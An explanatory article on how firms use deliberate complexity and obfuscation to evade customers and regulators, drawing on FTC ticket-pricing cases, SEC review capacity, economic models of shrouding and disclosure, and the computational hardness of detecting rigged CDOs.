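# Deliberate complexity and opacity as a way of escaping regulatory scrutiny

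## What deliberate complexity is and why intent is hard to prove

Deliberate complexity means making a product, a price, a corporate structure or a disclosure harder to understand than it needs to be, so that customers, investors or regulators do not see what is going on. Economists usually call it obfuscation and have studied it mainly in retail markets. Accounting researchers look for it in annual reports, and legal scholars in the documents companies send to government agencies.

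Concert tickets are a simple example. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and seven states sued the ticket seller Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster advertised prices without the mandatory fees, which came to as much as 44% of the cost of a ticket, and added them only at the end of the purchase. Buyers did see the full total before they paid. But the complaint alleges that they had to click a dropdown button to see the fees separately, while a clock counted down, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *FTC and AGs Rally for Fans in Ticketmaster and Live Nation Lawsuit* (2025). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

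### Complexity, opacity and obfuscation

Complexity is the amount of work a competent reader needs to understand a product, structure or document. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Opacity means that outsiders cannot understand something, and a firm can create it through complexity or by withholding information. Obfuscation is complexity that someone adds to make a thing harder to understand, so using the word makes a claim about purpose.

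Economists often use the term more broadly. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) applies it to "practices that frustrate consumer search or make it less damaging to firms". This includes sales tactics that leave each individual offer clear.

Obfuscation differs from secrecy and from lying. A firm that hides a side contract is being secret, and one that reports a loan as a sale is lying. A firm can obfuscate without doing either, by disclosing every fact accurately but in a form that leaves the reader uninformed. For example, the FTC alleges that the third price display a buyer reached on StubHub, a ticket resale site, listed several fees and charges but no total, which presumably left the buyer to add them up. An investigator can test a lie against the facts and secrecy against a duty to disclose, but a long, accurate and tangled document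 may contain no single sentence that the investigator can cite as a violation. Some cases fall into more than one category. The fee in the Ticketmaster case is what economists call a shrouded price, a part of the total price that buyers do not see or do not think about when they choose, and the FTC treats the low advertised price as plain deception.

Whether obfuscation benefits a firm depends largely on how much effort the firm needs to create a complex product, structure or document, and how much an overseer needs to work out what it does. A lawyer might need a day to add a subsidiary to a chain of companies, and an examiner might need a week to trace the payments that run through it. Ellison and Wolitzky model shoppers and sellers in *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation*. They find that if obfuscation costs firms nothing, some firms must engage in it in equilibrium (the state in which no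 firm gains by changing its behaviour), unless searching is already so hard that shoppers would pay the highest price anyway. Making information easier to examine does not necessarily solve the problem. Ellison and Ellison argue in *Search and Obfuscation in a Technologically Changing Retail Environment* that the internet made it easy to search for prices and thereby gave firms more reason to make it hard again. Both results concern shoppers and may not hold for regulators.

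### How an overseer works

An overseer is a regulator, tax authority, bank supervisor, auditor or court that must judge a firm's conduct. Courts wait for others to bring them cases. Most other overseers receive filings and select some to examine with a fixed number of staff hours. The Division of Corporation Finance at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reads public companies' reports, is a good example because both the SEC and its internal watchdog have described its work in detail.

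According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the law requires the Division of Corporation Finance to give every reporting company some level of review at least once every three years. Staff select companies for additional review using criteria that the Division does not publish, in order to protect the process. A review can cover the whole filing, only the financial statements and the discussion around them, or a few specific issues. If something looks wrong or unclear, staff send the company written comments, and the company's explanation often settles the point. Staff finish many reviews without commenting, and the SEC warns that a review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete and accurate.

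The SEC has few staff to review company filings. Its Office of Inspector General counted just under 300 employees for more than 7,400 companies in *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025). In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, those employees completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports, or about 11 a year for each employee, including managers and support staff. They also screened 9,531 filings for share offerings, mergers and similar transactions, and reviewed 3,352 of them. Cover-to-cover reviews were uncommon, and two of the nine industry offices completed none in the two years. Between February 2025 and the audit's publication that August, 27 of 299 employees left or agreed to leave.

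Complexity could matter to such an office because it limits how many filings the office can examine properly. If the office has 10,000 hours a year and each filing takes 20 hours to understand (invented figures), it can examine 500. If the average rises to 40 hours, it must either examine 250 or give all 500 half the time they need. The SEC's three-year duty sets a minimum number of companies to review, so the SEC would have to make each review less thorough. A single firm that makes its own filing harder to understand barely changes the office's total workload, but it may well reduce how much of that filing an examiner gets through in the time available.

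A deliberately complex filing may also attract the examiners it was meant to put off, because the SEC states that it concentrates on disclosure that appears to break its rules or to be "materially deficient in explanation or clarity". It is hard to tell from the selection process whether complexity attracts more scrutiny than it deters. The law requires staff to consider six factors when they choose companies for extra reviews: past restatements of results, a volatile share price, a large market value, out-of-line price-to-earnings ratios at emerging companies, importance to a sector of the economy, and anything else relevant. None of the five specific factors measures how hard a filing is to understand. The Inspector General's auditors found that the Division had drafted guidance on only one factor, market value, and that only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded why it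 had picked a company.

### Three audiences

Customers, investors and regulators examine the same firm under different conditions. A customer makes a small purchase in a few minutes, cannot compel an answer and rarely gains enough from careful reading to justify the effort. An investor has more money at stake, can pay analysts, and can refuse to buy an investment that nobody will explain or insist on a lower price. A regulator cannot simply decline to deal with a firm. It has trained staff and can demand information, but its staff must cover thousands of firms, and it cannot act on suspicion alone because it has to justify its decisions, sometimes in court.

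Evidence of how complexity affects customers or investors can therefore overstate or understate its effect on regulators. A fee that catches a buyer under time pressure is easy for an FTC lawyer to understand and describe. Excessive information, on the other hand, works only against readers who are obliged to read it. Most customers would simply close a document of several thousand pages, but an American agency writing a rule has to consider all the comments it receives, however long. The legal scholar Wagner (2010) coined the term information capture for gaining control of a regulatory decision by supplying excessive information, and argued that the legal system gives participants reasons to supply too much information rather than too little.

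A motive to mislead customers also doesn't establish a motive to evade regulators. Ticketmaster's alleged gain came from buyers who would have balked at the full price, and it would have been the same if no regulator existed. To show that a firm uses complexity to escape scrutiny, an investigator needs evidence that the complexity made the firm harder to oversee and that the firm intended this.

### Three explanations of complexity

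Critics tend to attribute complexity to concealment, saying that firms add it because they gain when readers fail to understand. Another explanation is business need, since some things are complicated because of what they do. A bond backed by thousands of loans will always take longer to explain than one that makes a single payment on a fixed date.

The remaining explanation is that firms are responding to complicated rules. Wagner developed it in a later book with Will Walker, *Incomprehensible!*. In an extract in Yale Journal on Regulation's *On Wendy Wagner's Fascinating New Book Incomprehensible!*, she writes that even a "dedicated, public-minded company" can find that rules lead it to produce long paper trails rather than make sure anyone understands them. A reviewer in The Regulatory Review explains how this happens with comments on proposed rules. A company that may later want to sue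 the agency protects that right by raising every conceivable concern now, so its lawyers write enormous submissions whether or not they wish to confuse anybody. Wagner also describes "savvy actors" who benefit from making information hard for weaker audiences to process, so one set of documents can contain both kinds of behaviour.

Each explanation leads to different expectations, at least in principle.

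| Explanation | What an observer would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Complexity gathers where readers' mistakes earn the firm money or where its results are poor; managers reject a clearer version because readers would understand it | The firm spends money on explaining the complex part, or gains nothing from confusion |
| Business need | Complexity follows what the firm does; private deals between well-informed parties contain just as much | A simpler version would do the same job at the same cost, and managers knew it |
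| Complicated rules | Complexity rises across all the firms under a rule soon after it starts, and falls when it ends | Firms under the same rule differ widely, or go far beyond what it demands |

In practice, a firm can have both legitimate and evasive motives for the same structure. A special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up to hold particular assets and debts, can protect lenders from the rest of a firm's troubles and also hide debt from analysts. A firm may create one to protect lenders and later keep it because it hides debt. Its intent is then even harder to establish, because it added nothing in order to confuse and only chose not to simplify what it already had.

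Deliberate complexity is also not a reliable sign of a bad product. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer who chooses both how good a product is and how hard its quality is to assess. It separates the designer's choice from the product's inherent complexity and from the buyer's own ability. When a buyer already leans towards accepting, closer study can only hurt the designer, because an imperfect reading might wrongly suggest that a good product is bad. Even the maker of a good product therefore has a reason to complicate it. Conversely, the maker of a bad product that buyers are about to reject may simplify it and hope that they misread it. The result assumes that no buyer can learn the quality for certain. If simplification allowed certainty, designers in the model would make only good products and keep them simple. Certainty is rare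 enough in finance and regulation that the result seems relevant there, so evidence that a firm complicated something on purpose does not establish that it had a defect to hide.

### Why cases seldom settle the question

The best evidence of intent is inside the firm. According to the FTC, Ticketmaster's executives privately acknowledged that the pricing was deceptive and kept it after internal research showed that people were less likely to buy when they learned the true cost upfront. If the documents confirm this, they are close to ideal evidence of concealment. Managers would have compared a clear version with an unclear one and kept the unclear one because it was unclear, which no outsider could have learned from the checkout page.

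Getting such documents before a court takes years. On 28 September 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the FTC's suit, finding that it plausibly alleges that "ambiguous and vague" disclosures duped consumers (Atkins, 2026, *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case*). The judge did not decide whether the claims are true. Ticketmaster called the suit "misguided", and the case moved to discovery, in which the company must hand over internal records (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). As of November 2026, the FTC had proposed a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation one in October 2028 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

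Many cases end sooner and reveal less about intent. In April 2026, StubHub agreed to pay $10 million over how it displayed ticket prices from 12 to 14 May 2025, the first three days of an FTC rule requiring sellers to show the total price of live-event tickets, including mandatory fees. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the company chose to "slow-walk compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case* (2026). StubHub neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026). Over three days, an outsider can't distinguish a company that stalls on purpose from one that is late with a software change. The FTC had little need to do so, because its rule depends on what the seller displays, not why. Such rules are easier to enforce, but for the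 same reason they produce few findings about motive.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show when a firm would profit from complexity, and computational theory can show how hard a hidden defect is to find, but neither can show that a particular firm acted on the opportunity. Laboratory experiments give better evidence of intent because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can observe whether people who gain from confusion choose to create it. Experiments also directly measure how much readers misunderstand, though the participants are seldom professional examiners with weeks to spend and the power to ask questions.

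With market data, researchers can measure effects at full scale, such as how much buyers overpay, but they have to infer intent from patterns, such as complexity rising with the seller's margin. Intent is even harder to infer from company filings. Researchers can compare thousands of them with later results, yet a bad year is often complicated to describe honestly, so a correlation could reflect either business need or concealment. Balance sheets show what a structure kept out of view, but not why. Investigators who obtain internal emails can sometimes show why, and theirs is the strongest evidence of intent. However, they open cases on firms already under suspicion, so their cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is. The records of auditors and rule-makers are the most direct evidence of effects on overseers, because they show the hours spent, the errors missed and the comments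 that had to be answered. They seldom contain anything about what the firm was thinking.

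## Economic models of why firms profit from complexity

In the simplest economic model of disclosure, firms gain nothing by hiding information from buyers. Later models of deliberate complexity each relax one of its assumptions, and their predictions about prices, quality and competition conflict.

### Why hiding should fail

The benchmark model is from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). A salesman knows several facts about his product and earns more the more he sells. He can report or conceal any fact, but he cannot lie, either because the buyer can check what he says or because the law forbids false claims. The buyer knows the salesman's incentive and what he can and cannot do when deciding how much to buy.

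In an invented example, a product is worth 100, 80, 60 or 40 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 70. Sellers whose products are worth 100 or 80 would do better by proving it. Buyers would then realise that a silent seller's product is worth 60 or 40 and would offer only 50, so the seller with 60 would prove it too. Only the seller with 40 would stay silent, and buyers would then know exactly what that product is worth. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom proves that if the buyer responds sensibly to every report, the seller always ends up disclosing everything relevant.

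*Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett 2024), a report for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains why the same reasoning should make obfuscation unprofitable. If consumers infer that only firms with something to hide would obfuscate, they won't buy from those firms. The same reasoning should also protect regulators, since Milgrom gives a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator as one example of his game.

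But the result holds only under strong conditions: communication costs nothing, the buyer notices when the seller is holding something back, and the buyer can take in everything the seller reports. Milgrom also works out what happens when the last condition fails. If a product has 20 test results and the buyer has time for three, the seller reports the best three. The buyer can infer that the other 17 are no better than the worst of those three, but not how bad they are. The buyer's scepticism no longer leads to full disclosure, though it still puts some pressure on the seller, because a buyer shown only two results would assume the worst about the missing one. An examiner with a fixed number of hours is in much the same position.

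### Shrouded prices

Some buyers do not suspect a hidden price because they never think about it. Gabaix and Laibson presented the best-known model of such buyers in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), where they asked why competition does not expose hidden prices. One of their main examples was printer ink. They cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. On Hewlett-Packard's website, the printing cost took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information about that printer. Moving it closer would have cost almost nothing, so the layout is hard to explain as a business need.

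In their model, sellers offer a base product and an add-on, and can reveal the add-on's price for free. In an invented example, a hotel room costs 100 to supply. Extras such as parking and telephone calls cost nothing to supply but sell for 40, the most the hotel can charge before guests complain or find a last-minute way to avoid paying. Sixty percent of guests overlook the extras when they choose a hotel and end up paying for them. The other 40% foresee the charge and avoid it, for example by parking elsewhere, which takes effort they would pay 10 to avoid.

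The hotel earns 40 in extras from 60% of its guests, or 24 per guest on average. Guests who overlook the extras compare only room prices, so competing hotels cut the room price to 76, where they break even.

| Guest | Pays the hotel | Effort | Total cost to guest | Hotel's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the extras | 116 | 0 | 116 | 16 |
| Knows about the extras and avoids them | 76 | 10 | 86 | −24 |
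| Moves to an honest rival | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Now suppose an honest rival opens, charges 100 with all extras included, and advertises to warn guests about other hotels' charges. Guests who see the advertisements learn to avoid the extras, but they stay at the old hotel because it costs them 86 and the rival costs 100. The rival can't charge less than 100 without losing money on every guest. Its campaign therefore costs the old hotel money without winning the rival any guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching customers to avoid a trap makes them less profitable to every firm, so no firm wants to teach them, even if doing so is free. The old hotel can't get rid of its informed guests by raising the room price, because that would also drive away the guests who overlook the extras.

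The result depends on how many buyers overlook the add-on. If only 20% did, the hotel would earn 8 per guest from extras and charge 92 for the room. For informed guests, the room plus the effort of avoiding the extras, valued at 10, would come to 102, so they would choose the honest rival at 100. In general, shrouding survives when the share of buyers who overlook the add-on, multiplied by its price, exceeds the effort of avoiding it. Here the threshold is 10 divided by 40, or 25%. This suggests looking for shrouding among charges that are large, widely overlooked and easy to avoid once a buyer knows about them.

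In this example, the hotels break even whether or not they shroud, and in the general model total industry profit is the same either way. Shrouding moves money from guests who overlook the extras to guests who don't, and the informed guests waste some effort. An investigator who looks for unusually high profits as a sign of deliberate concealment could therefore miss it.

The example also doesn't fit mandatory fees like those in the Ticketmaster case, because informed buyers must pay them too. If the extras were compulsory, the hotel would charge 60 for the room and 40 for the extras, and everyone would pay 100. An honest rival charging 100 would offer informed guests the same total, so it would still have little reason to pay to inform guests.

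Gabaix and Laibson doubt that regulators can easily fix this. A regulator could make printer manufacturers display the cost of ink per page, but a bank account gives access to thousands of services with their own fees, and no single number summarises them. They write that "nobody yet knows how to compel transparency". They expect that customers will learn about any particular fee over time and that firms will invent new ones.

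### Competition and confusion

In a 2009 model by the economist Carlin, complexity raises sellers' profits. The sellers offer identical products, so none of the complexity comes from business need. Each seller chooses a price and how complicated to make it. Buyers who understand the prices go to the cheapest seller, and the rest pick a seller at random. As Gu and Wenzel (2020) explain in *Curbing Obfuscation*, any seller can increase the number of buyers who choose at random by making its own price more complex.

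When a seller adds complexity, some informed buyers become confused. If there are five sellers, each gets a fifth of these newly confused buyers. Informed buyers go to the cheapest seller, so a seller loses their business only if it was going to be the cheapest. Complexity therefore raises a seller's expected profit if its chance of being the cheapest is below one in five. This explains why sellers with higher prices also choose greater complexity, one of the implications that Beckett draws from Carlin's model. Beckett adds that the sellers never all settle on one price or compete prices down to cost.

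In Carlin's model, a larger share of sellers choose complexity when there are more competitors. Suppose each rival has an even chance of undercutting a particular seller. With one rival, this seller is the cheapest half the time and would get half of any confused buyers, so it gains nothing from complexity. With four rivals, it is the cheapest only one time in 16 but would still get a fifth of the confused buyers, so it gains by complicating its price. If each seller's complexity confuses the same number of buyers whatever its rivals do, the share of sellers that choose complexity is 50% in a market of two, 67% in a market of five and 77% in a market of ten.

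This depends on confused buyers buying anyway. In Gu and Wenzel's model, buyers refuse any offer they do not understand, and a seller that obfuscates makes only its own offer harder to understand. Even so, one of the two sellers obfuscates. Some customers then understand only the rival's price, so the rival has less need to cut it. The obfuscating firm gains more from the weaker competition than it loses from customers who refuse its offer. The clearer seller usually charges more, which is the opposite of Carlin's result.

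In their model, helping consumers see through complexity can lead firms to add more of it and can even leave consumers worse off, while making obfuscation more expensive for firms always reduces it. By the same logic, anything that made complexity cheaper to produce would increase obfuscation.

The evidence on whether competition protects buyers from complexity is mixed, even in simple settings. In Beckett's laboratory markets, going from two sellers to four reduced the extra price buyers paid because of complexity from about 69% to 38%, but buyers made mistakes twice as often.

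### What a disclosure mandate can do

In Carlin's model, competing sellers use complexity against each other's customers. The economist Persson shows that a seller with no competitors can also have a reason to add complexity if the law forces it to disclose unfavourable information.

In one model, a buyer with limited attention must decide which features of a product to look into. The seller would prefer not to mention a bad feature, but a mandate requires disclosure, so the seller lists it among many irrelevant ones. The buyer could check each item to see whether it matters, but checking takes effort, and each additional irrelevant item makes a check less likely to find anything important.

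Suppose, with invented figures, that finding the one bad clause in a contract would save the buyer 30, and that checking each clause takes time the buyer values at 1. In a contract with ten clauses, the first check has a one in ten chance of finding the bad clause and so is worth 3 on average, and the buyer starts reading. With 200 clauses, the first check is worth only 0.15, and the buyer doesn't start. The seller has disclosed everything the law requires, but the buyer knows no more than before. In Persson's model, a simple disclosure mandate can leave welfare unchanged.

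A regulator might respond by requiring short, clear disclosures. Persson finds that the seller may then complicate the product itself. For example, it could replace one charge of 50 with 50 charges of 1, each described in plain English. A buyer who has time to understand only five of them learns of 5 in total charges and buys anyway. No rule about wording or format can prevent this, because the complexity is in the product, so the regulator may have to intervene in how firms design products.

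The tactic works on buyers who would buy if they learned nothing more. When a buyer is inclined to refuse, the seller needs the buyer's attention and so has a reason to explain the product well. The same firm could therefore be clear with sceptical readers and overwhelm trusting ones.

Persson's result also makes it harder to test whether firms' documents are complex because the rules are complicated. Documents could grow longer across a whole industry soon after a disclosure rule starts because firms are responding to complicated rules, or because they want to bury what the rule makes them disclose. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know whether the added material is irrelevant and whether the firms with the most to hide added the most.

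### When complex products are good ones

Gabaix and Laibson, Carlin, and Persson all describe complexity that works against buyers. Asriyan and colleagues show that complexity can also accompany better products, and that more competition can reduce it. As the previous section explained, even the maker of a good product may not want a trusting buyer to look at it too closely.

Their model assumes that no buyer can learn a product's quality for certain, and that the buyer is rational and understands the seller's incentives, unlike the hotel guests who overlook the extras. It also assumes that the seller can influence how much the buyer learns but cannot fully control it, because this depends partly on the subject and on the buyer's own ability. If the buyer accepts the product, the seller earns more from a bad one than from a good one, and so is tempted to cheat.

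Quality and complexity can then move together or in opposite directions, depending on what has changed in the market. If buyers' alternatives get worse, buyers become less picky, and sellers respond with worse and more complex products. If sellers' interests move closer to those of buyers, products improve and buyers trust them more, which also makes complexity more attractive to sellers. A rise in complexity alone therefore does not show whether products have become better or worse.

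Adding honest sellers, whose interests match the buyer's, may not help at first. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, the other sellers respond by making bad products more often, so average quality and complexity stay the same. Outcomes improve only once there are so many honest sellers that the others already make only bad products.

Asriyan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Carlin about competition because complexity affects buyers differently in their model. Carlin's sellers use it to stop buyers from comparing offers, which matters more as the number of rivals grows. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, it affects only what the buyer learns about the seller's own product. A buyer who can easily try another seller becomes harder to please, so sellers compete by offering products that are good and simple.

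An overseer's job looks more like the second case. An examiner reading a company's accounts usually has to decide whether they are acceptable, not whether they are better than other companies' accounts. Complexity that prevents comparison should therefore matter less to the examiner than complexity that hides a problem in a single document. But the examiner also cannot switch to another company, and without that option the pressure towards good, simple products disappears.

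### When breaking a rule pays

Buyers can punish a seller by going elsewhere, while an overseer can impose a penalty. In the standard economic account of deterrence, a rule deters a firm when the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a firm would gain $10 million by breaking a rule, the penalty is $50 million, and the overseer detects 30% of breaches. The expected penalty is $15 million, so the firm does better by complying. If the firm can halve the detection rate to 15% by complicating its accounts, the expected penalty falls to $7.5 million and the breach earns $2.5 million on average. The firm would then profit from the breach if the added complexity cost less than $2.5 million. A firm already breaking the rule would pay up to $7.5 million for the same complexity, because it would save that much in expected penalties.

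The overseer would have to raise the penalty above $66.7 million or get the detection rate back above 20% to restore deterrence. Making the firm hand back its gain on top of paying the penalty would not be enough, because at a detection rate of 15% the expected cost would be 15% of $60 million, or $9 million, which is still less than the gain.

Whether complexity would halve detection depends on how the overseer works. Suppose the 30% comes from examining half of all firms each year and finding 60% of the breaches in the accounts examined. If complexity doubles the work but the examiner has the same number of hours, the examiner might find only 30% of them, which gives the 15% in the example. (Some defects might escape however many hours the examiner has, because finding them is computationally hard.) But if the overseer examines every firm that files unclear accounts, detection goes back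 up to 30% and the firm gains nothing. This could happen, since the SEC says that it concentrates on unclear disclosure.

The formula leaves out a good deal. Firms may care about their reputation, managers may fear prison more than shareholders fear fines, and many firms comply without doing any such calculation. Firms are also unlikely to know the detection rate to within a few percentage points. But for any firm that weighs the risk at all, complexity can make a breach attractive even if the rule and the penalty stay the same.

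An overseer could in theory respond as Milgrom's buyer does, by assuming the worst about anything it cannot understand. This is practical when a firm needs permission to act, because the overseer can withhold approval until the firm explains itself. It is much harder when the overseer has to prove a violation, because a court will not usually conclude that a document hid a crime just because it was confusing.

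The overseer could also penalise the confusion itself. If it reliably fined any firm $3 million for accounts that an examiner could not follow, the plan in the example would lose $0.5 million on average, even if the examiner never found the breach. The fine would also fall on firms whose business really is that complicated and, if Asriyan and colleagues are right, on some firms that complicated a good product.

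## When hiding a defect is easy and finding it is computationally hard

In the deterrence example, an examiner with enough extra hours would have found the breach. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge, 2012) describes a case in which extra hours would not help. A bank tells buyers exactly which kinds of loan are in each of its products, but it can still rig some of the products unnoticed because checking them would take more computation than any buyer could manage.

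### How pooling protects buyers

In a typical securitisation, a bank sells a batch of mortgages to a special purpose vehicle, which raises the money by selling notes to investors and pays them out of the borrowers' repayments. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), the vehicle divides the notes into tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the junior one has lost everything.

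A shorter article with the same title, in *Communications of the ACM* (2011), uses a pool of 100 mortgages as an example. Each mortgage has a 10% chance of default and pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, so the pool is worth $90 million on average. The senior tranche gets the first $80 million and the bank keeps the rest. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche falls short only when more than 20 borrowers default, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

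Now suppose the true default rate is 15% and only the bank knows it. The pool is worth $5 million less, but the senior tranche loses only about $150,000, because it still pays in full about 93% of the time. (The article gives roughly 99.9%, which is correct for a default rate of 10%.) Most of the loss falls on the junior tranche that the bank kept, so the buyer has much less reason to worry about what the bank knows.

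Arora and colleagues measure that worry as a lemon cost, an idea from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, one car in five is a worthless lemon, and only sellers can tell which. Buyers will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars will then sell only if they value them at least $200 less than buyers do, and that $200 is the lemon cost. For a financial product, the lemon cost is the average payout if no loans are bad minus the average payout if the seller has placed the bad loans where they do the most harm. Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a bank selling a single CDO can bring the lemon cost close to zero as the pool grows.

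### How a seller can rig the pools

A large bank that sells many CDOs decides which loans go into each one. In Arora and colleagues' model, loans come in classes, such as mortgages made in New Jersey to borrowers with similar credit scores. Every loan in a lemon class will default. Loans in the other classes default half the time, an unrealistic rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. Buyers know all this and can see which classes each CDO draws on, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons. The simplest product in the model, a binary CDO, pays a fixed sum if defaults stay within a threshold and nothing otherwise.

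In an invented example, a bank packages 10,000 classes of 40 loans each into 1,000 products of 400 loans each. All the loans in 100 of the classes are lemons, which always default, while other loans default half the time. A product without lemons has about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 10, so the bank sets the failure threshold at 230. If it distributes the loans at random, each product gets about four lemons and perhaps two of the 1,000 products fail. If it instead puts all 4,000 lemons into 50 products, 80 in each, about 43 of the 50 fail. Those products average 240 defaults, 80 from the lemons and 160 from the other 320 loans. When a product fails, the bank pays the buyer nothing and keeps whatever its good loans bring in.

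Only a fifth of the loans in a rigged product are bad, which is enough because chance defaults largely cancel out. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2009) compare this to an election in which a bloc about the size of the square root of the electorate can swing the result if everyone else votes at random. In a product of 10,000 loans with a similar threshold, 3% bad loans would be enough to make it fail half the time.

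The paper describes the arrangement as a network, with the products in one row, the loan classes in another, and a line from each product to every class it contains. Random dealing spreads the lines evenly. In the rigged version, the 50 products and the 100 lemon classes have 4,000 lines between them, where chance would give about 200. Computer scientists call such a cluster a dense subgraph, and Arora and colleagues call this one a "booby trap". A cluster this dense practically never arises by chance, so a buyer who finds one has reason enough to refuse the products, even without knowing which classes are lemons.

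### Why finding the cluster is believed infeasible

Some problems are much easier to set than to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two numbers from the result takes a search. If the result had 1,000 digits, no existing computer could recover them in any plausible time. Arora and colleagues imagine a contract that pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor of some 1,000-digit number. A seller who made the number by multiplying two others could estimate what the contract is worth, while even Goldman Sachs "would have no idea what to pay for it".

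No bank sells that contract, so the paper's contribution is to find the same asymmetry in something like an ordinary CDO. In the small example above, a buyer would catch the bank by comparing every pair of products, which a computer can do almost instantly. Two rigged products each contain 80 of the same 100 classes, so they share at least 60, while two honest products share about 16. To hide the cluster, the bank needs a bigger market and a looser cluster, with so many lemon classes that each rigged product can take a different selection. No pair then looks unusual, and the excess overlap shows only in the group as a whole.

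The buyer could search for the group by brute force. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses an example with 1,000 products and 1,000 loan classes, a few of which are lemons. If the buyer knew there were ten lemon classes, it could take every possible set of ten and count how often those classes appear in each product. Each count is quick, but there are about 260,000 billion billion sets. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need roughly eight million years.

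A problem with a huge number of combinations isn't necessarily hard, because a cleverer method may avoid trying them all, as comparing pairs did. Arora and colleagues survey the known shortcuts, including counting small loops in the network and using optimisation to put a ceiling on how dense any cluster could be. Each works only if the cluster is large or dense enough, so the bank can evade them by keeping its cluster just below the limit. The paper then assumes that, below those limits, no method can tell a rigged network from a random one in feasible time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially.

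### What the hidden cluster costs

The table gives the lemon cost for a buyer with unlimited computing power, who can rule out a cluster, and for a real buyer, who can't. *n* is the number of lemon classes and *N* is the number of all classes. The figures apply the paper's formulas to invented sizes (four times as many classes as products, and 400 loans per product). The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough proportions matter. A CDO² is a CDO made of other CDOs.

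| What the bank sells | Unlimited buyer | Real buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | *n* | *n* |
| Binary CDOs | 0.2*n* | 2*n* |
| Ordinary tranched CDOs | 0.01*n* | 0.1*n* |
| Binary CDO² | about 0 | *N*/4 |
| Ordinary tranched CDO² | about 0 | 0.1*n* |

A real buyer of binary CDOs does worse than if the bank had sold the loans directly, because each failure also wipes out the payments from the good loans in the product. A binary CDO² promises to pay *N*/4 in total. In an ordinary tranched CDO, a default can cost investors no more than the loan itself, so even a rigged CDO is safer than the bare loans, though it gives much less protection than economic theory predicts. The paper's claim that derivatives can make the lemon problem worse therefore applies mainly to binary products. Arora and colleagues reply that real tranches are partly binary too, since even a small loss can bring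 a rating downgrade and a collapse in price.

Buyers who know that they can't check will pay less, and honest banks then bear the cost. In the paper's worked example, a bank values a dollar of loans at 90 cents because it would rather have cash. A tenth of its loan classes are lemons, and buyers think the share could be anything from zero to a fifth. The bank's loss from being unable to convince them, as a share of what the loans would be worth without lemons, is:

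- 6.23% if it sells the loans directly
- 1% if it sells one well-designed CDO
- 2.34% if it sells many CDOs to buyers with unlimited computing power
- 8.54% if it sells many CDOs to real buyers

The bank would lose 9% by selling nothing. In Milgrom's model of disclosure, sceptical buyers push sellers of good products to prove their quality. But this bank has already disclosed how it built every product, and its buyers still can't tell whether it was honest.

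### Can anyone prove it afterwards?

Once loans start to default, buyers know more. If every loan in a class has failed, the class is almost certainly a lemon, and the cluster becomes easy to find. Arora and colleagues show how buyers could lose this advantage. Suppose good classes have default rates from 20% to 80%, and lemon classes from 50% to 80%. Lemons still default more on average (65% against 50%), but half the good classes have default rates in the same range. Buyers would know that they had lost money but would be unable to identify the cluster. The proof relies on a further assumption about a slightly different kind of network, in which buyers might be able to tell that a cluster exists but not where it is.

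An overseer looking only at the products would then be unable to tell concealment from business need, since a rigged set looks like an honest set that had bad luck. Detecting the rigging is computationally hard only without a list of the classes the bank believed were bad. If the bank wrote one down, an overseer who can demand internal records would need only seconds to count how often those classes appear in each product.

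### How much the result establishes

The result depends on an unproven assumption about typical cases. Finding the densest cluster is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method solves every case if a widely held conjecture is right. But a bank needs the cluster to be hard to find in ordinary rigged networks, not just the worst ones. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post by someone who works on such problems, says that typical cases are probably hard too, but that progress on them is far more likely than progress on the conjecture. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the *Communications of the ACM* article, calls the assumption plausible but says that it could be false.

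Evidence on whether this problem is hard is mixed. Cryptographers have proposed an encryption scheme that relies on a version of it being hard, though with smaller clusters and a second assumption. But researchers keep finding conditions under which efficient methods work. *Provably Finding a Hidden Dense Submatrix among Many Planted Dense Submatrices* (Olanubi, Agar and Ames, 2026) does so for a closely related problem. Arora and colleagues accept that better algorithms would reduce the lemon cost in their model.

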